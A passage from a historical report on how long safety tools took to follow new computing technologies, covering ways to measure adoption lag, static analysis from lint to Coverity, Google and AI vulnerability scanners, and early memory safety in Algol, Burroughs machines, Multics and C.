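# Did Safety Tools Lag or Lead New Computing Technologies? Five Histories and What They Suggest for AI Oversight

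## How to tell whether a safety tool came early or late

In computing, a safety tool is software, hardware or a language feature that prevents, finds or contains harmful behaviour in a computing system, such as a virus scanner. A computing paradigm is a new way of building or using computers that many people adopt. Examples include the C programming language, the web and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model acts on a user's behalf. New paradigms bring new dangers, and sooner or later someone builds tools against them. The timing has some practical importance now because many people are building tools to test, monitor, understand or limit what AI systems do, and earlier paradigms are among the few sources of evidence on how long such work takes. The five histories below cover static analysis, memory safety, sandboxing, web security and smart-contract auditing.

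Whether a safety tool came early or late depends on which date one counts. Its first working version may predate the danger, yet the tool may not reach most people until twenty years too late.

The same confusion has arisen in medicine, where people in health policy often repeat that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the number to three estimates that covered different parts of the process. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another followed citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first estimate added up results from separate studies of different stages. When Morris and colleagues allowed for the range in just one of those studies, the total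 was anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

### Five dates and three lags

Security researchers met the same difficulty with individual flaws, and some of them dealt with it by dating several events instead of one. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) listed seven events in a flaw's life: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, wide publicity, "scripting" (when someone automates the attack so that unskilled people can use it) and death. By their convention, a flaw exists only once people might deploy the product, so internal development and testing do not count. They also accepted that many discovery dates are unknowable, because the finder may never tell anyone. Both are good reasons to count from public events.

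The case of phf shows why a report should date a fix separately from the protection it brings. Phf, a small program that came with two web servers and looked up names and telephone numbers, had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the server. The person who found the flaw disclosed it on a mailing list on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining the correction followed within weeks. Reported break-ins rose steeply only in August, after someone had released an attack script in June, and they continued until November 1998. The counts miss many break-ins because they include only those that victims chose to report to CERT/CC, an American centre that collects security incidents. This makes them less reliable as a measure of scale, but they are still good evidence that attacks went on for more than two years after a fix existed.

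The history of a whole kind of tool needs five dates:

- *Arrival*: the paradigm reaches the public.
- *Description*: someone describes the danger in public.
- *First tool*: a tool against that danger works, if only in its inventor's hands.
- *Availability*: ordinary developers can get the tool and use it without the inventor's help.
- *General protection*: the tool is on by default, so that it works for people who change no settings, or most of those who need it use it.

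Three lags follow from these dates by subtraction:

- invention lag = first tool − arrival
- adoption lag = general protection − first tool
- protection lag = general protection − arrival = invention lag + adoption lag

A negative invention lag means that the tool worked before the paradigm reached the public, not that it protected anybody. If a tool works five years before a paradigm arrives and becomes the default 25 years after it arrives, the invention lag is −5 years, the adoption lag is 30 years and the protection lag is 25 years. Historians could disagree about whether safety led or trailed badly in this case, depending on whether they report only the invention lag or only the protection lag.

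The dates of description and availability are not used in the subtraction, but they help explain its results. A tool that appeared in year 14 came quickly if the danger was first described in year 12, but the delay needs explaining if the danger was described in year 1. The date of availability divides the adoption lag into the time it took to make a tool usable and the time it took to get people to use it.

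General protection includes defaults because most people do not look for new tools, and a default reaches even late adopters without requiring them to decide. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) borrows a scheme from Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread in many fields. Rogers classed 2.5% of a technology's likely users as innovators, 13.5% as early adopters and 34% as an "early majority". Another 34% adopt once most of the doubt has gone or the pressure has grown, and the last 16% adopt only when failure looks impossible or a manager or customer orders them to.

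### How long software ideas usually take

A long adoption lag suggests neglect only if other software ideas spread faster. In 1985, at the eighth International Conference on Software Engineering, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle presented a study of how long such ideas took to spread. According to Pfleeger, they gathered case studies of technologies that mostly began in the 1960s and 1970s, few of which had much to do with safety. These included compiler construction, structured programming, abstract data types, the Unix operating system, the Smalltalk-80 language, models for estimating costs, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), and even military paperwork such as US Air Force Regulation 800-14.

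Redwine and Riddle followed each technology through six phases, with a recognisable event at each boundary:

1. Basic research, until a key idea or a clear statement of the problem appears.
2. Concept formulation, while ideas circulate informally, until a paper or demonstration presents a clear solution.
3. Development and extension, until there is something people can use.
4. Internal enhancement and exploration, in which the developers try it on real problems, until outsiders start using it.
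5. External enhancement and exploration by a wider group, until there is substantial evidence of its value.
6. Popularization, with marks at 40% and 70% of the community.

These phases fit the five dates fairly well. Development and extension ends around the date of the first tool, popularization starts around the date of availability, and general protection falls somewhere between the 40% and 70% marks, unless a default brings it sooner.

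According to Pfleeger, technologies took an average of 17 years to get from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin, with a range of 11 to 23 years. Once developed, a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available, a period that overlaps with the 17 years. The 17 years end when a technology is ready to spread, well before majority use.

Even the starting date is in dispute. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, a master's thesis that examines how later writers used the study, counts the 23 years from basic research, one phase earlier than Pfleeger does. Shaw, Klein and Ross (2025), in *Revisiting Abstractions for Software Architecture and Tools to Support Them*, also count from basic research, and give 15 to 20 years "with high variance". In their own field, software architecture, which is the study of how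 the large parts of a software system fit together, they date basic research to the 1970s, concept formation from 1989, and popularization from 2008. Reaching popularization therefore took 19 years counting from concept formation, as Pfleeger does, or around 30 or more counting from basic research. Locklear considers software architecture fully mature by about 2000.

The study has other weaknesses. Pfleeger complains that Redwine and Riddle were imprecise about what a "technology" is, and it is hard to see why an operating system and a procurement standard would progress at the same rate. The study covered fourteen cases, by Locklear's list, which Redwine and Riddle themselves said was too few to establish a normal course. They also advised against using figures like the 17 years as a forecast, because it would be difficult if not impossible to predict one technology's timeline from those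 of others.

The average also leaves out technologies that had not yet reached popularization, so it probably understates how long popularization takes. In 1985 only six of the technologies on Locklear's list had reached that stage, among them Unix and structured programming. Formal verification and abstract data types had not, and software metrics were still in development. The technologies on the list also date from before developers could download a new tool in a minute.

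Later evidence suggests that the whole process is still slow, even though distribution is faster. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) repeats an earlier finding that major new ideas take at least 10 years, and more often 15, to go from initial research to commercial success. Research on speech recognition began in earnest in the early 1970s, but a successful product for recognising continuous speech on personal computers did not appear until 1997. The Council drew its cases from ideas that became billion-dollar industries, so this evidence also leaves out failures. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) reports that a series of studies by the ACM, a professional society, found that some ideas took up to 15 to 20 years to reach industrial use.

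*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used far more data and a narrower measure. It examined about 70,000 citations from US patents to research on how people interact with computers. The average gap between paper and patent was 10.5 years and growing. A citation shows only that an inventor or a patent examiner knew of the paper, not that the research reached a product in use.

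These studies measure different intervals, so their rough agreement on 10 to 20 years is as suspect as the 17-year figure for medicine. They do support the modest conclusion that safety tools are not alone in spreading slowly. A safety tool that took 15 years to get from a first paper to a dependable product took about as long as Unix-era software ideas in general, so explaining the delay doesn't require a special theory of why people neglect safety, though explaining a 40-year delay would.

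It is harder to say whether safety tools mature more slowly than other technologies. Locklear applied the six phases to software security by sorting fifty highly cited publications. In the thesis, Locklear dates the start of basic research to 1995 and finds too little evidence that the field had reached popularization by 2019. Those 24 years are already longer than Redwine and Riddle's slowest case. But publications are a poor guide to what programmers do, and a field as broad as software security may never have a single date when it arrived.

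### What happens when the paradigm spreads faster

How late a safety tool comes depends on how quickly people adopt the technology, as well as on how quickly the tool matures. In an invented case, a paradigm arrives in year 0, someone conceives a tool against one of its dangers in year 3, and the tool takes the average 17 years to mature, so it is ready in year 20. If most of the paradigm's eventual users have adopted it by year 10, they spend at least 10 years without the tool, or at least 18 if they have adopted it by year 2.

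In general, if *c* is the year of conception, *m* the years to maturity and *a* the year in which the paradigm reaches majority use, then

unprotected years of majority use = *c* + *m* − *a*

and a result of zero or less means that the tool was ready in time. With *c* fixed at 3, Redwine and Riddle's fastest, mean and slowest times give these results:

| Years to mature | Tool ready in year | Unprotected years if majority use comes in year 10 | Unprotected years if majority use comes in year 2 |
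|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| 17 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 23 | 26 | 16 | 24 |

In every row, toolmakers work at the same pace for both paradigms, yet the fast paradigm leaves its users exposed for eight more years. So a widening gap between one paradigm and the next is not by itself a sign that toolmakers have become slower or more careless. The protection lag does not show this difference in exposure, because it is counted from the paradigm's arrival and is at least 20 years in both versions of the average case. To judge how much a lag mattered, we need to know how many people were using the paradigm during the lag.

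Building tools faster helps less than one might hope. If the 17 years were halved to 8.5, the slow paradigm would have only a year and a half of exposure, but the fast one would still have nine and a half. At the average pace, work on a tool would have to begin 15 years before the paradigm arrived for the tool to be ready by year 2. That is possible only if someone can foresee the danger, or if the tool already exists for some other purpose.

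The model treats a tool as useless until it is ready and universally used immediately afterward, when in fact some people use early versions and many ignore finished ones. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that *m* does not depend on *a*. A paradigm that spreads quickly brings money, attackers and frightened customers, all of which may help get tools ready sooner. Redwine and Riddle found, in Locklear's summary, that adoption is almost immediate where a crucial need is already clear. The main question the model leaves open is how far that kind of pressure can shrink *m*.

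### Structural and contingent delay

That uncertainty is why this report separates two kinds of lag. Structural lag would recur with almost any new paradigm, no matter who built it. Contingent lag resulted from particular choices, incentives or accidents, and people could have avoided it.

Similar delays across technologies whose builders had very different motives would suggest that the lag was structural. So would a delay that persisted even though people with money and a strong interest in shortening it tried to do so. The best evidence would be a tool that depended on knowledge nobody could have had in advance, for example because the danger appeared only once millions of strangers used the system.

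The clearest evidence of contingent lag is a negative invention lag followed by a long adoption lag, where the tool already existed and the builders of the paradigm knew of it but left it out. The lag may still not be contingent if the machines of the day were too limited to run the tool. A comparable product from the same years that included the protection is strong evidence that they were not. A delay that ends abruptly when one company changes a default or one regulator writes a rule also suggests contingent lag, because whoever ended it could perhaps have done so earlier.

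The usual slowness of software ideas does not prove that the lag is structural, because a usual delay may still be avoidable. Redwine and Riddle listed several things that slowed their cases, including high cost, purchasing contracts that discouraged new methods, and practitioners who felt threatened by changes to familiar work. Institutions can change some of these, but Redwine and Riddle thought the process could be sped up only to a limited extent.

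Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020), in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, say the path from medical research to use can be shortened by adding resources, working in parallel, starting a stage before the previous one has proved successful, and improving procedures. They also hold that some delay is desirable because it gives people time to find out whether a treatment is safe and works. Drugs for HIV/AIDS had the shortest final-stage trials because US regulators accepted more risk and let companies apply for approval before they had completed large human trials.

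Hanney and colleagues wrote in June 2020, when the COVID-19 vaccines were still in trials. A Chinese team had published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, and some developers were running animal studies alongside their first human trials instead of before them. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared. Measured from the sequence's publication, most of the usual delay was avoidable, with trade-offs. But the Oxford group, one of the developers, had already been working on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and had built much of its method before COVID-19 emerged. The Oxford vaccine took years if that earlier research is included.

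## Static analysis: checking programs without running them

A static analyser is a program that looks for faults in another program's code without running it. Testers, by contrast, run the program on inputs they choose and find only the faults those inputs trigger.

The C function below withdraws money from a bank account. It uses a lock, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. A function that takes a lock must release it, or every later user of the account will wait forever.

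```c
int withdraw(struct account *a, int amount)
{
    lock(a);
    if (amount > a->balance)
        return -1;
    a->balance -= amount;
    unlock(a);
    return 0;
}
```

A checker for this rule tracks only whether the function holds the lock. The state starts as "not held" and changes to "held" at `lock(a)`. The checker then follows both paths through the `if`. When the account has enough money, the function subtracts the amount, releases the lock and returns, so the state is "not held" again and the checker reports nothing. When the customer asks for too much, the function returns −1 while it still holds the lock, and the checker reports that line. A tester could easily miss this fault, because a refused withdrawal looks normal and the program hangs only when someone next tries to use the account.

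### Sound and unsound analysis

Larger functions are harder to check because each additional `if` can double the number of paths. Twenty in a row can produce more than a million paths, and a loop can produce an unlimited number. A checker can limit this growth by merging paths where they rejoin. If the function holds the lock on one path but not on the other, the checker records "perhaps held" and analyzes the code after that point only once.

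Merging paths loses information. Suppose a function takes a lock only `if (shared)` and later releases it only `if (shared)`. The function is correct because the two tests always agree, but a checker that merges paths records only that the lock is "perhaps held" at the end. If it reports a fault, the report is a false positive, a warning about a fault that doesn't exist. If it never warns in uncertain cases, it will miss functions that do fail to release the lock. A sound analyser always warns in such cases, so it misses no fault of the kind it checks for, but it usually produces more false positives. An unsound analyser omits some of these warnings, so it can miss real faults.

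Better engineering can reduce the number of doubtful cases but not eliminate them. Johnson (1978) pointed out in *Lint, a C Program Checker* that deciding whether a program ever calls `exit`, the function that ends it, is equivalent to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot, two researchers in France, published a general theory of sound analysis in 1977 under the name abstract interpretation. The analyser works through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. A description can be "perhaps held" or a range of numbers, so if *x* lies between 0 and 9, then *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 10. The analyser goes round each loop repeatedly, widening its description until another round changes nothing. The analysis is sound as long as every description covers everything that could happen. A paper on Astrée, an analyser that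 the Cousots and others built on this theory, appeared in 2005, 28 years after the theory was published, though Astrée was not the first of its kind. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) still mentions it only as something that developers in specialised fields such as aerospace may use.

### Lint and the tolerant compilers

Most programmers met static analysis in a simpler form. C grew out of two languages, BCPL and B, that had no types. A type tells the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, what a piece of memory holds, such as a character, a whole number or a pointer (the address of another piece of memory). Dennis Ritchie, who designed C, dates its essentials to early 1973. C had types by then, but he writes in *The Development of the C Language* (1993) that compilers in 1977, "and even well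 after", did not flag code that mixed up whole numbers and pointers. They also did not check that a function received the types of data it expected, or that a program stayed within the bounds of an array.

Ritchie gives several reasons. The designers kept accommodating existing programs written in the older, typeless style. Type safety seemed less important then than it did later. Ritchie also avoided the problem of checking separately compiled files against each other. Memory was scarce too, since the group's first PDP-11 computer had 24 kilobytes and the operating system took half of it.

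Steve Johnson of Bell Labs turned his own C compiler into a checker called lint, which he described in a memo dated 26 July 1978. Lint reads all of a program's files together and compares, for example, each function's definition with every use of it. Johnson gave "both historical and practical" reasons for keeping lint separate from the compiler. Compilers were fast partly because they skipped such checks, especially between files, while lint could take longer to check the whole program.

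That was sensible on the computers of the day, but it made checking optional. Programmers had to run a separate command, read the output and decide to act on it, and the compiler would accept the program either way. According to Ritchie, many programs in the older style persisted, and so did compilers that accepted it. In 1989 the committee standardising C added argument types to function declarations, so that compilers could do one of lint's main checks themselves. Even then the committee felt unable to ban the old form, because too much existing code used it.

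The invention lag for C's type errors was about five years if counted from 1973, but close to zero if counted from 1978, when the first widely available book on the language came out. Yet 11 years after Johnson's memo, even this one check was still optional.

Johnson also recognized the problem of false alarms, which would later keep programmers away from such tools. He wrote in the memo that warnings that something "might be a bug" are easy to generate, but if too few of them point to real bugs, they lose their credibility and hide the important ones. Lint had this problem with its warning about any function that returned a value on one path but reached its end without returning one on another. The check found some potentially serious bugs, but it also gave false warnings when the second path ended in a call to `exit`, and it accounted for a good part of lint's useless output.

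### What Coverity's founders had not expected

In June 2000 William Bush, Jonathan Pincus and David Sielaff published a description of PREfix, an analyser that Microsoft used on its own C and C++ code. Two years later a group around Dawson Engler of Stanford University turned a research tool into a commercial product, Coverity. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) recounts what followed and introduces the tool with the same rule about locks as the example above. Both tools were deliberately unsound. Coverity skipped code it couldn't handle, including entire files, so that it could find many real faults in millions of lines with few false positives. Researchers still argued about deliberate unsoundness around 2000, but it later became normal for commercial tools.

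Most customers ran Coverity as part of the nightly build, when a company's computers recompile all its software, and they wanted it to finish within 12 hours. It therefore had to analyze at least 1,400 lines a minute, or about a million lines a night. The founders had expected problems of this sort. They had assumed that, beyond the analysis itself, they needed only "a pretty box" and some salesmanship.

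Coverity's engineers hadn't expected trouble getting hold of the code. Every company built its software in its own way, often one that nobody fully understood, and refused to let outsiders change anything. The engineers at first recorded the commands that a build printed and then replayed them. One large customer had to reinstall Linux after every run, because Coverity's script misread a directory name and the customer's build then deleted every file on the machine.

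Then the tool had to parse the code. Compilers accept many things that the C standard forbids, and programmers eventually write whatever a compiler accepts. One illegal line in a file that all the others include could stop Coverity from parsing any of the code, and customers blamed the tool because their own compiler had accepted the line. For each of 18 common compilers, the company wrote between 160 and 1,848 lines of code to turn the compiler's dialect into something closer to standard C. A full-time team did this work and never finished. C's early permissiveness thus created some extra work for the people who later tried to make C programs safer.

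The third surprise was how people responded to the errors the tool found. Some programmers, shown an error that would crash their product, shrugged and said that a customer would call. One wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Managers wanted the number of bugs to fall over time, so they were unhappy when a better version of the tool found more. At one company, version 2.4 had found about 2,400 errors and the staff had fixed about half of them. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600, and the manager was furious. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% from one release to the next, so it gave up some analyses that would have found more errors. For years it also left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, because many users could not follow the explanations.

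The same users ignored the tool once more than about 30% of its warnings were false, and they also labelled true warnings as false if they did not understand them. Coverity therefore aimed for less than 20% false positives in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred reducing false positives to finding more bugs.

By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed the product. It had become much easier to sell because a typical programmer no longer responded with "Huh?" or "Lint? Yuck." Lint's reputation had still hindered its successors three decades after Johnson's memo. Some of this delay looks structural. Bessey and colleagues argue that a few researchers checking a few programs could not have come across the oddities that thousands of programmers produce.

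### Getting programmers to act on warnings

Having bought or built a tool, a company still had to get people to use it. Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, a 2013 study led by Brittany Johnson of North Carolina State University, interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at one large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. They described their experience, worked with a tool while thinking aloud, and suggested better designs. The researchers then sorted the remarks by subject and counted how many people had made each kind of complaint:

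| Subject of complaint | Developers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Results hard to understand | 19 |
| Hard to adjust to one's needs | 17 |
| Poor fit with the way they work | 15 |
| Output, including false positives and sheer volume | 14 |
| Weak support for teams | 9 |

All 20 thought the tools worthwhile. The sample is small and includes only people who had already used one, so the study can't measure how many developers had never heard of these tools. But it suggests that accuracy is only part of the problem, because a true warning is useless if nobody understands it, as Coverity's salespeople had also found.

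Google made three failed attempts at static analysis before it found an approach that worked. In 2006 it began running FindBugs, a free Java analyser, over all its Java code every night and listing the results on a web page that few engineers visited. Next, a small team sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports on 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. The team then posted warnings as comments in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it is added to the codebase. Google dropped that system in 2011, partly because too many false positives had made developers lose confidence in it.

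The version that lasted at Google showed warnings during code review and strictly limited how many could be unhelpful. Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. Up to 10% of a check's warnings in code review may be effective false positives, a limit Sadowski admits choosing "somewhat arbitrarily". Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the team switches off a check that draws too many complaints until its author improves it. A few checks with no effective false positives run in the compiler and stop the build. Before turning one on, the team fixes every existing instance in Google's code so that developers don't suddenly get errors from old code. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

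Facebook's experience shows how much it matters where a warning appears. Its engineers first ran their analyser, Infer, overnight and assigned the results to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When Infer began commenting on changes during code review, developers fixed over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false positives were the same. When Facebook released Infer as open source in 2015, it put the figure at around 80%. During review, developers were already thinking about the code, and the warning nearly always concerned something they had just written. Google's third failure shows that good placement is not enough if too many warnings are wrong.

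Static analysis became the default at Google about 40 years after lint, and Google is only one company. Much of this delay seems avoidable, since Google's checks are mostly simple and Johnson had explained in 1978 why a tool must not raise too many false alarms. But Google keeps nearly all its code in one place and builds it with one system, which spared its engineers the worst of the problems Coverity faced. Coverity, with 700 customers, could not have cleaned up everyone's code before switching on a new check.

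### AI systems that find flaws

Since 2025 AI systems have done a growing share of this work. They read code as a static analyser does, but many can also write and run an attack to confirm that a fault is a vulnerability, meaning a fault that attackers can exploit. GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* describes this process in Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH: one group of AI agents scans the code, another disputes each finding, and a last stage builds a working attack. Some of its developers came from the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, with a program that found and patched real bugs, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). The numbers can be large. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic,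 as the security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*

Curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, has an unusually detailed record of false reports. In 2025 people flooded the project with AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, shows one in his slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), which blamed an imaginary crash on a function that did not exist. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. In March junk reports almost disappeared, while the total number of reports rose to about double the 2025 rate, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

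On 5 November 2026, curl received an email claiming 45 vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service with which Anthropic checks important open-source software. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the project had signed up for the service. Stenberg confirmed five of the reports (11%) as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. The share of false reports was therefore 9% if any real bug counts as a success, and 89% if only vulnerabilities do. The 9% figure would just meet Google's limit, although Google counts warnings that developers ignore rather than warnings that are untrue. The 89% figure matters more to a small team that must treat every claimed vulnerability as urgent until someone has checked it.

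AI systems are unsound too. In late August 2026, Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security found nothing more to report in curl. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE found six more vulnerabilities, according to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) separately credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl.

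AI has shortened the search for flaws. Coverity's engineers had to write a checker for each kind of fault, while a general model can look for many kinds at once. Much of the delay now comes from having people check and fix what the models find. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software: an AI scan of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each. In October 2026 curl was at one point receiving about 10 new reports a day. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that its maintainers had decided to handle all but the most serious in public so that outsiders could help.

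Some companies are taking on part of this burden. In a pilot with MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Microsoft also delivers confirmed findings as alerts inside tools that developers already use (Microsoft, 2026, *Beyond the benchmark*), much as Google and Facebook learned to do.

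How well AI can write the fixes is in dispute. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) cites a study by the software company 1Password in which AI systems fully fixed complex vulnerabilities, without materially changing what the program did, only 26% of the time. According to a later review, some of the study's instructions told the AI to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. The review also found that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test. The two figures are compatible because a patch can block one attack but leave the program vulnerable to another.

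Attackers can use the same models, and in some ways their task is easier. They need only one exploitable flaw and can discard reports that lead nowhere, whereas maintainers have to deal with every report and then persuade users to install the update. Finding flaws faster would not have stopped the attacks on phf, which continued long after a fix existed. Fixes can even help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to install the patch.

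Schneier expects a more dangerous period followed by a lasting advantage for defenders, because a fixed flaw is gone for good and AI will eventually check all software as people write it. Stenberg reports that new findings in curl tend to be less serious, which gives this view some support. But few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, and many older devices will never receive an update.

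## Memory safety existed before C and was left out

Many of the faults that static analysers look for in C code are memory errors. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory outside the data it is supposed to use. C leaves this to the programmer, although some languages and computers had enforced much of it ten years before C appeared.

### What a bounds check does

An array is a sequence of items stored side by side in memory. The code below creates an array of ten whole numbers and then writes to an eleventh element, which doesn't exist. C counts from zero, so the ten elements are `a[0]` to `a[9]`.

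```c
int a[10];
int i = 10;
a[i] = 7;
```

Suppose the array starts at address 1000 and each number takes four bytes. Element *i* is then at address 1000 + 4*i*, and the array ends at address 1039. When *i* is 10, the program writes to address 1040, where it may be keeping something else, such as a customer's balance. A bounds check is a test that runs just before the access and prevents this:

```c
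if (i < 0 || i >= 10)
    stop_with_error();
a[i] = 7;
```

In some languages the compiler automatically adds a bounds test to array accesses, so programmers can't forget it. The test takes a little time, and the array's length has to be available wherever the program uses the array. On a PDP-11, the computer for which Dennis Ritchie wrote the first C compiler, the extra instructions take up at least six bytes of memory per access. A program with 1,000 array accesses would grow by at least 6,000 bytes, about a quarter of the memory in the first PDP-11 that Ritchie's group used.

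Bounds checks provide only part of memory safety. A program can also keep using memory after releasing it for reuse, and C relies on the programmer to prevent that error too.

The 1973 Unix program su lacked a small memory-safety check. The program gives full control of the machine to a user who enters the administrator's password, but it stored whatever the user typed in an array of 100 characters without checking the length. The fault came to light after the only known copy of that version of Unix turned up on a tape. spinellis.gr's *An initial analysis of the discovered Unix V4 tape* (2025) dates the version to November 1973. sigma star's *Fixing a Buffer Overflow in UNIX v4 Like It’s 1973* (2025) describes how a long password crashed su, and how adding a counter and a comparison fixed it, increasing the source code from 741 to 811 bytes. The fault received an official vulnerability number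 in March 2026, 52 years after the program's release, according to Coopersmith's *Buffer overflow in /bin/su from UNIX v4* (2026).

### Checked arrays in the early 1960s

In the early 1960s Tony Hoare designed a compiler for the language Algol 60 at Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer. The first version reached customers in mid-1963. Programs compiled with it checked every array index against the array's upper and lower bounds each time they used it. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980) calls the principle behind this "security", meaning that a program should always give either a result or an error message the programmer could understand, and should never make the computer run wild.

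Years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted to switch off the checks in finished programs to make them run faster. The customers unanimously said no, because they knew how often such errors happened in real use. Hoare told this story in his 1980 lecture accepting the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and expressed "fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned the lesson. In any respectable branch of engineering, he said, omitting such elementary precautions "would have long been against the law".

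Elliott's customers had no memory to spare. Hoare also insisted on compact code, because a program even one word too long for main memory could not run. The company later abandoned a larger software project for the same computer, losing more than thirty man-years of work, largely because nobody had calculated how much memory the software would need.

The American company Burroughs built array bounds checking into its hardware. On the B5000, introduced in 1961, a program reached each array through a descriptor, a word of memory that held the array's address and length. According to *Early Descriptor Architectures*, the processor compared the index with the length before it calculated the address. A computer at Rice University, begun in 1959, also stored the lengths but left the comparison to software. Checking in hardware could add very little time. A former user of the later Burroughs B6700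 wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that the machine could potentially check the bounds and fetch the data at the same time. Few manufacturers followed quickly, and Mayer (1982), in *The Architecture of the Burroughs B5000*, wrote that the machine's features were only then appearing in new computers.

### Multics

The operating system Multics had several protections against memory errors. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs developed it as a "computer utility", a large machine that many customers would share. Its designers conceived it in 1965 and made security a goal from the start, because customers with conflicting interests would need protection from one another. Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested its security for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. Their 2002 paper, *Thirty Years Later*, found "essentially no buffer overflows" in the published history of Multics' security problems.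 A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, as su did with long passwords.

Karger and Schell gave part of the credit to PL/I, the language used for most of Multics. Every string of text in PL/I has a maximum length. If a program copies 200 characters into a string with a maximum of 100, the compiled code keeps the first 100 and drops the rest, even when full checking is off. A simple copy in C continues until it reaches the character that marks the end of the text, so it writes the other 100 characters over whatever comes next in memory. Multics could also detect when one separately compiled program passed another the wrong kind of data, which C programmers later needed lint to find.

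The hardware also made attacks easier. When a program calls a function, the computer records a return address, the place where it should continue when the function ends. It usually keeps this address in a region called the stack, along with the function's arrays. An attacker who overflows one of these arrays can replace the return address with the address of instructions hidden in the input, and the computer will then run them.

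Multics marked data as non-executable, so the processor would not run instructions placed there. Its stack also grew toward higher addresses, unlike the stacks of many other computers, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of the function's own return address. Each address consisted of a segment number and a position within that segment, so a program that ran off the end of a segment caused an error instead of reaching the next one.

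Karger and Schell acknowledged that these features did not make overflows impossible. Multics also had far fewer users and attackers than Unix later had, so some overflows may have gone unnoticed. But each feature would block a known step in an attack, which supports the explanation independently of the record.

Multics still had serious vulnerabilities. In 1974 Karger and Schell reported that it was "not certifiably secure", though its design principles were significantly better than those of other systems of the time. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Tom Van Vleck, who wrote the system's password code, describes a meeting at which the Air Force team handed over his password on a slip of paper. The team had found an obsolete function in the supervisor, the core of the operating system, that handled its arguments incorrectly. They used it to make the supervisor alter itself,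 which let them read any file. They also planted a harmless secret entrance, which bounds checks do not guard against, in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT. Honeywell, which sold the system, then unknowingly delivered the entrance to the Pentagon.

### How C lost the length of its arrays

Bell Labs left the Multics project in 1969, after its managers and researchers came to believe the system would arrive too late and cost too much. Some of those researchers, who knew Multics well, then created Unix. Ken Thompson began on a PDP-7 with 8,192 words of memory, about 18 kilobytes. The group occasionally thought about using Fortran, PL/I or Algol 68, but Ritchie recalls that writing a compiler for any of them seemed a hopelessly large task for its resources. The group also didn't much like PL/I. Thompson instead squeezed BCPL, which the Multics developers had considered and rejected,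 into 8 kilobytes and called the result B.

In BCPL and B, a ten-element array named `V` consisted of ten cells of memory and an extra cell, `V`, that held the address of the first. For `V[5]`, the computer added 5 to the address in `V` and used whatever was at the resulting address. The running program had no record of the array's length.

This arrangement caused trouble when Ritchie added structures, which group different kinds of data into one record. Each entry in a Unix directory contained a number and a file name of up to 14 characters. Ritchie wanted a structure to match those bytes exactly, but that left nowhere to put the extra cell with the array's address. He stopped storing the address and had the compiler produce it whenever the program mentioned the array's name. Most existing B code still worked, and C still follows this rule.

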